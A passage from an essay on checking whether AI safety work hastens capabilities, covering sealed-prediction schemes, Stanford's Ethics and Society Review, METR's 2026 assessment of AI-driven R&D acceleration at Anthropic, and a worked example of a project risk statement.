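The method is also easy to cheat. Suppose someone seals 100 vague guesses, each with a 2% chance of resembling a later success. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the person can leave the rest sealed. Requiring people to register every hash under their own name and eventually open them all would expose this, but it could also release ideas that are still dangerous.

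### Making funding depend on a review

Most of these procedures are voluntary, and the people who most need them may be the least likely to use them. Stanford University made one compulsory for some of its AI grants. Under its Ethics and Society Review, applicants describe the risks their research poses to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of academics from several fields reads the statement and may ask for changes. Applicants receive the money only after completing the process.

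Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) evaluated the review's first year, which covered 41 proposals. All the researchers who answered their survey were willing to go through the review again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project. Only about 26 people answered, so the uncertainty range for that figure is wide, from 37% to 77%. The evaluators had helped create the review, and they measured what researchers thought of it, not whether it prevented any harm. An applicant could satisfy the panel with a well-written statement and then carry on as planned, unless somebody checked later.

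No funder, laboratory or training programme in AI safety appears to have announced a similar requirement for capabilities externalities, though some may weigh them privately. The closest is a voluntary questionnaire that Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika included in their 2022 paper on risk analysis. Researchers who fill it in explain how their work improves safety more than general capabilities, and name a way it could hasten dangerous AI. A funder could easily adopt the questionnaire, but applicants would still be judging their own work unless the funder paid someone to challenge their answers.

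### What METR could check at Anthropic

Companies have begun to let outsiders check their estimates of how fast AI is advancing. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate. Its central figure was just below twofold, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

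The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that level. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from METR's full assessment, published the same week, that Anthropic appeared to have met it already.

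METR (2026) had already concluded in May that the same part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought a staff survey cited there provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

For the later assessment, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described this kind of access as "employee-like" and listed independence, which includes holding no shares in the company, as one of the things evaluators need. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly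 to analyse data.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. An index that combines many benchmarks gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing it gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so the estimated speed-up may not carry over to more complicated work.

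Employees' impressions alone would have been a poor guide. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure also doesn't measure how fast the models improve, because a researcher who prepares an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project and saw only the public version, showed how the two figures could fit together. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods, so doubling the rate of progress through methods alone requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding new methods, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten because improvements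 get harder to find. Her result is close to what the staff reported, but different assumptions would have given a quite different number.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore can't check most of that evidence, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR could at least disclose when Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it.

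People worried about acceleration also use Anthropic's reason for the redactions, and it may well be right. But the redactions also protect the company's lead, and nobody outside can tell how much of the redaction each motive explains. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Cotra (2026) had warned against relying on opaque judgement in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published before the assessment, because the field has no settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. One remedy would be for someone with legal powers to read the redacted parts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but wants Congress to subpoena the company and see the full version.

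METR has possible biases too. It noted that it could lose future access if it criticised the redactions. It also noted that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. However, Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so its prior beliefs probably did not produce the result.

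The assessment measured Anthropic's overall progress but did not estimate how much any safety project had added to it. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### A statement for an invented project

A team can combine several of these procedures in a one-page statement. Suppose a team wants to train AI agents to stop and ask when they aren't sure they have permission to do something. This could prevent agents from breaking into systems, but it could also make them reliable enough for companies to use them much more. Before starting, the team publishes the statement below. The team measures benefit and harm in percentage points of catastrophic risk and assumes that each day of acceleration adds 0.017 percentage points.

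| Question | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| How large is the benefit? | A 20% chance of lowering risk by 0.1 point, for an expected 0.02 |
| How large is the harm? | 0.4 of a day of acceleration, or about 0.007 |
| What does an opponent estimate? | A 10% chance of success and one full day, for a benefit of 0.01 and a harm of 0.017 |
| What is the crux? | That the training won't improve agents' general ability |
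| How will the team test it? | Train one copy of a small model with the method and another on unrelated material, then give both 2,000 ordinary programming tasks |
| What would change the plan? | A gain of more than 5 percentage points on those tasks |
| What happens then? | The team stops, keeps the method private and publishes only its test of whether agents ask permission |
| What else could the team do? | Build only the test, for an expected benefit of 0.005 and almost no acceleration |
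| Who gains if it goes ahead? | Two members hope to be hired by an AI company |
| When will the team look back? | After 12 months, with the opponent writing half of the report |

By the team's estimates, the full project is worth a net 0.013 point and beats building only the test, but by the opponent's estimates the test is clearly better. Readers can see that the two sides differ by a factor of two on the chance of success and 2.5 on the acceleration, and can ask each side for its reasons.

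The opponent also improved the experiment by increasing the number of programming tasks from the planned 200 to 2,000. With only 200 tasks, a difference of 5 points could easily arise by chance. Using 2,000 reduces the typical chance error to less than 2 points.

If the trained copy then does 8 points better, the team has to stop and be careful how it announces this. If it reported that the method unexpectedly improved programming, every AI company would know where to look. The team should therefore agree with its opponent beforehand to announce only that the project has ended under its published rules, and to have the opponent confirm privately that the result was real.
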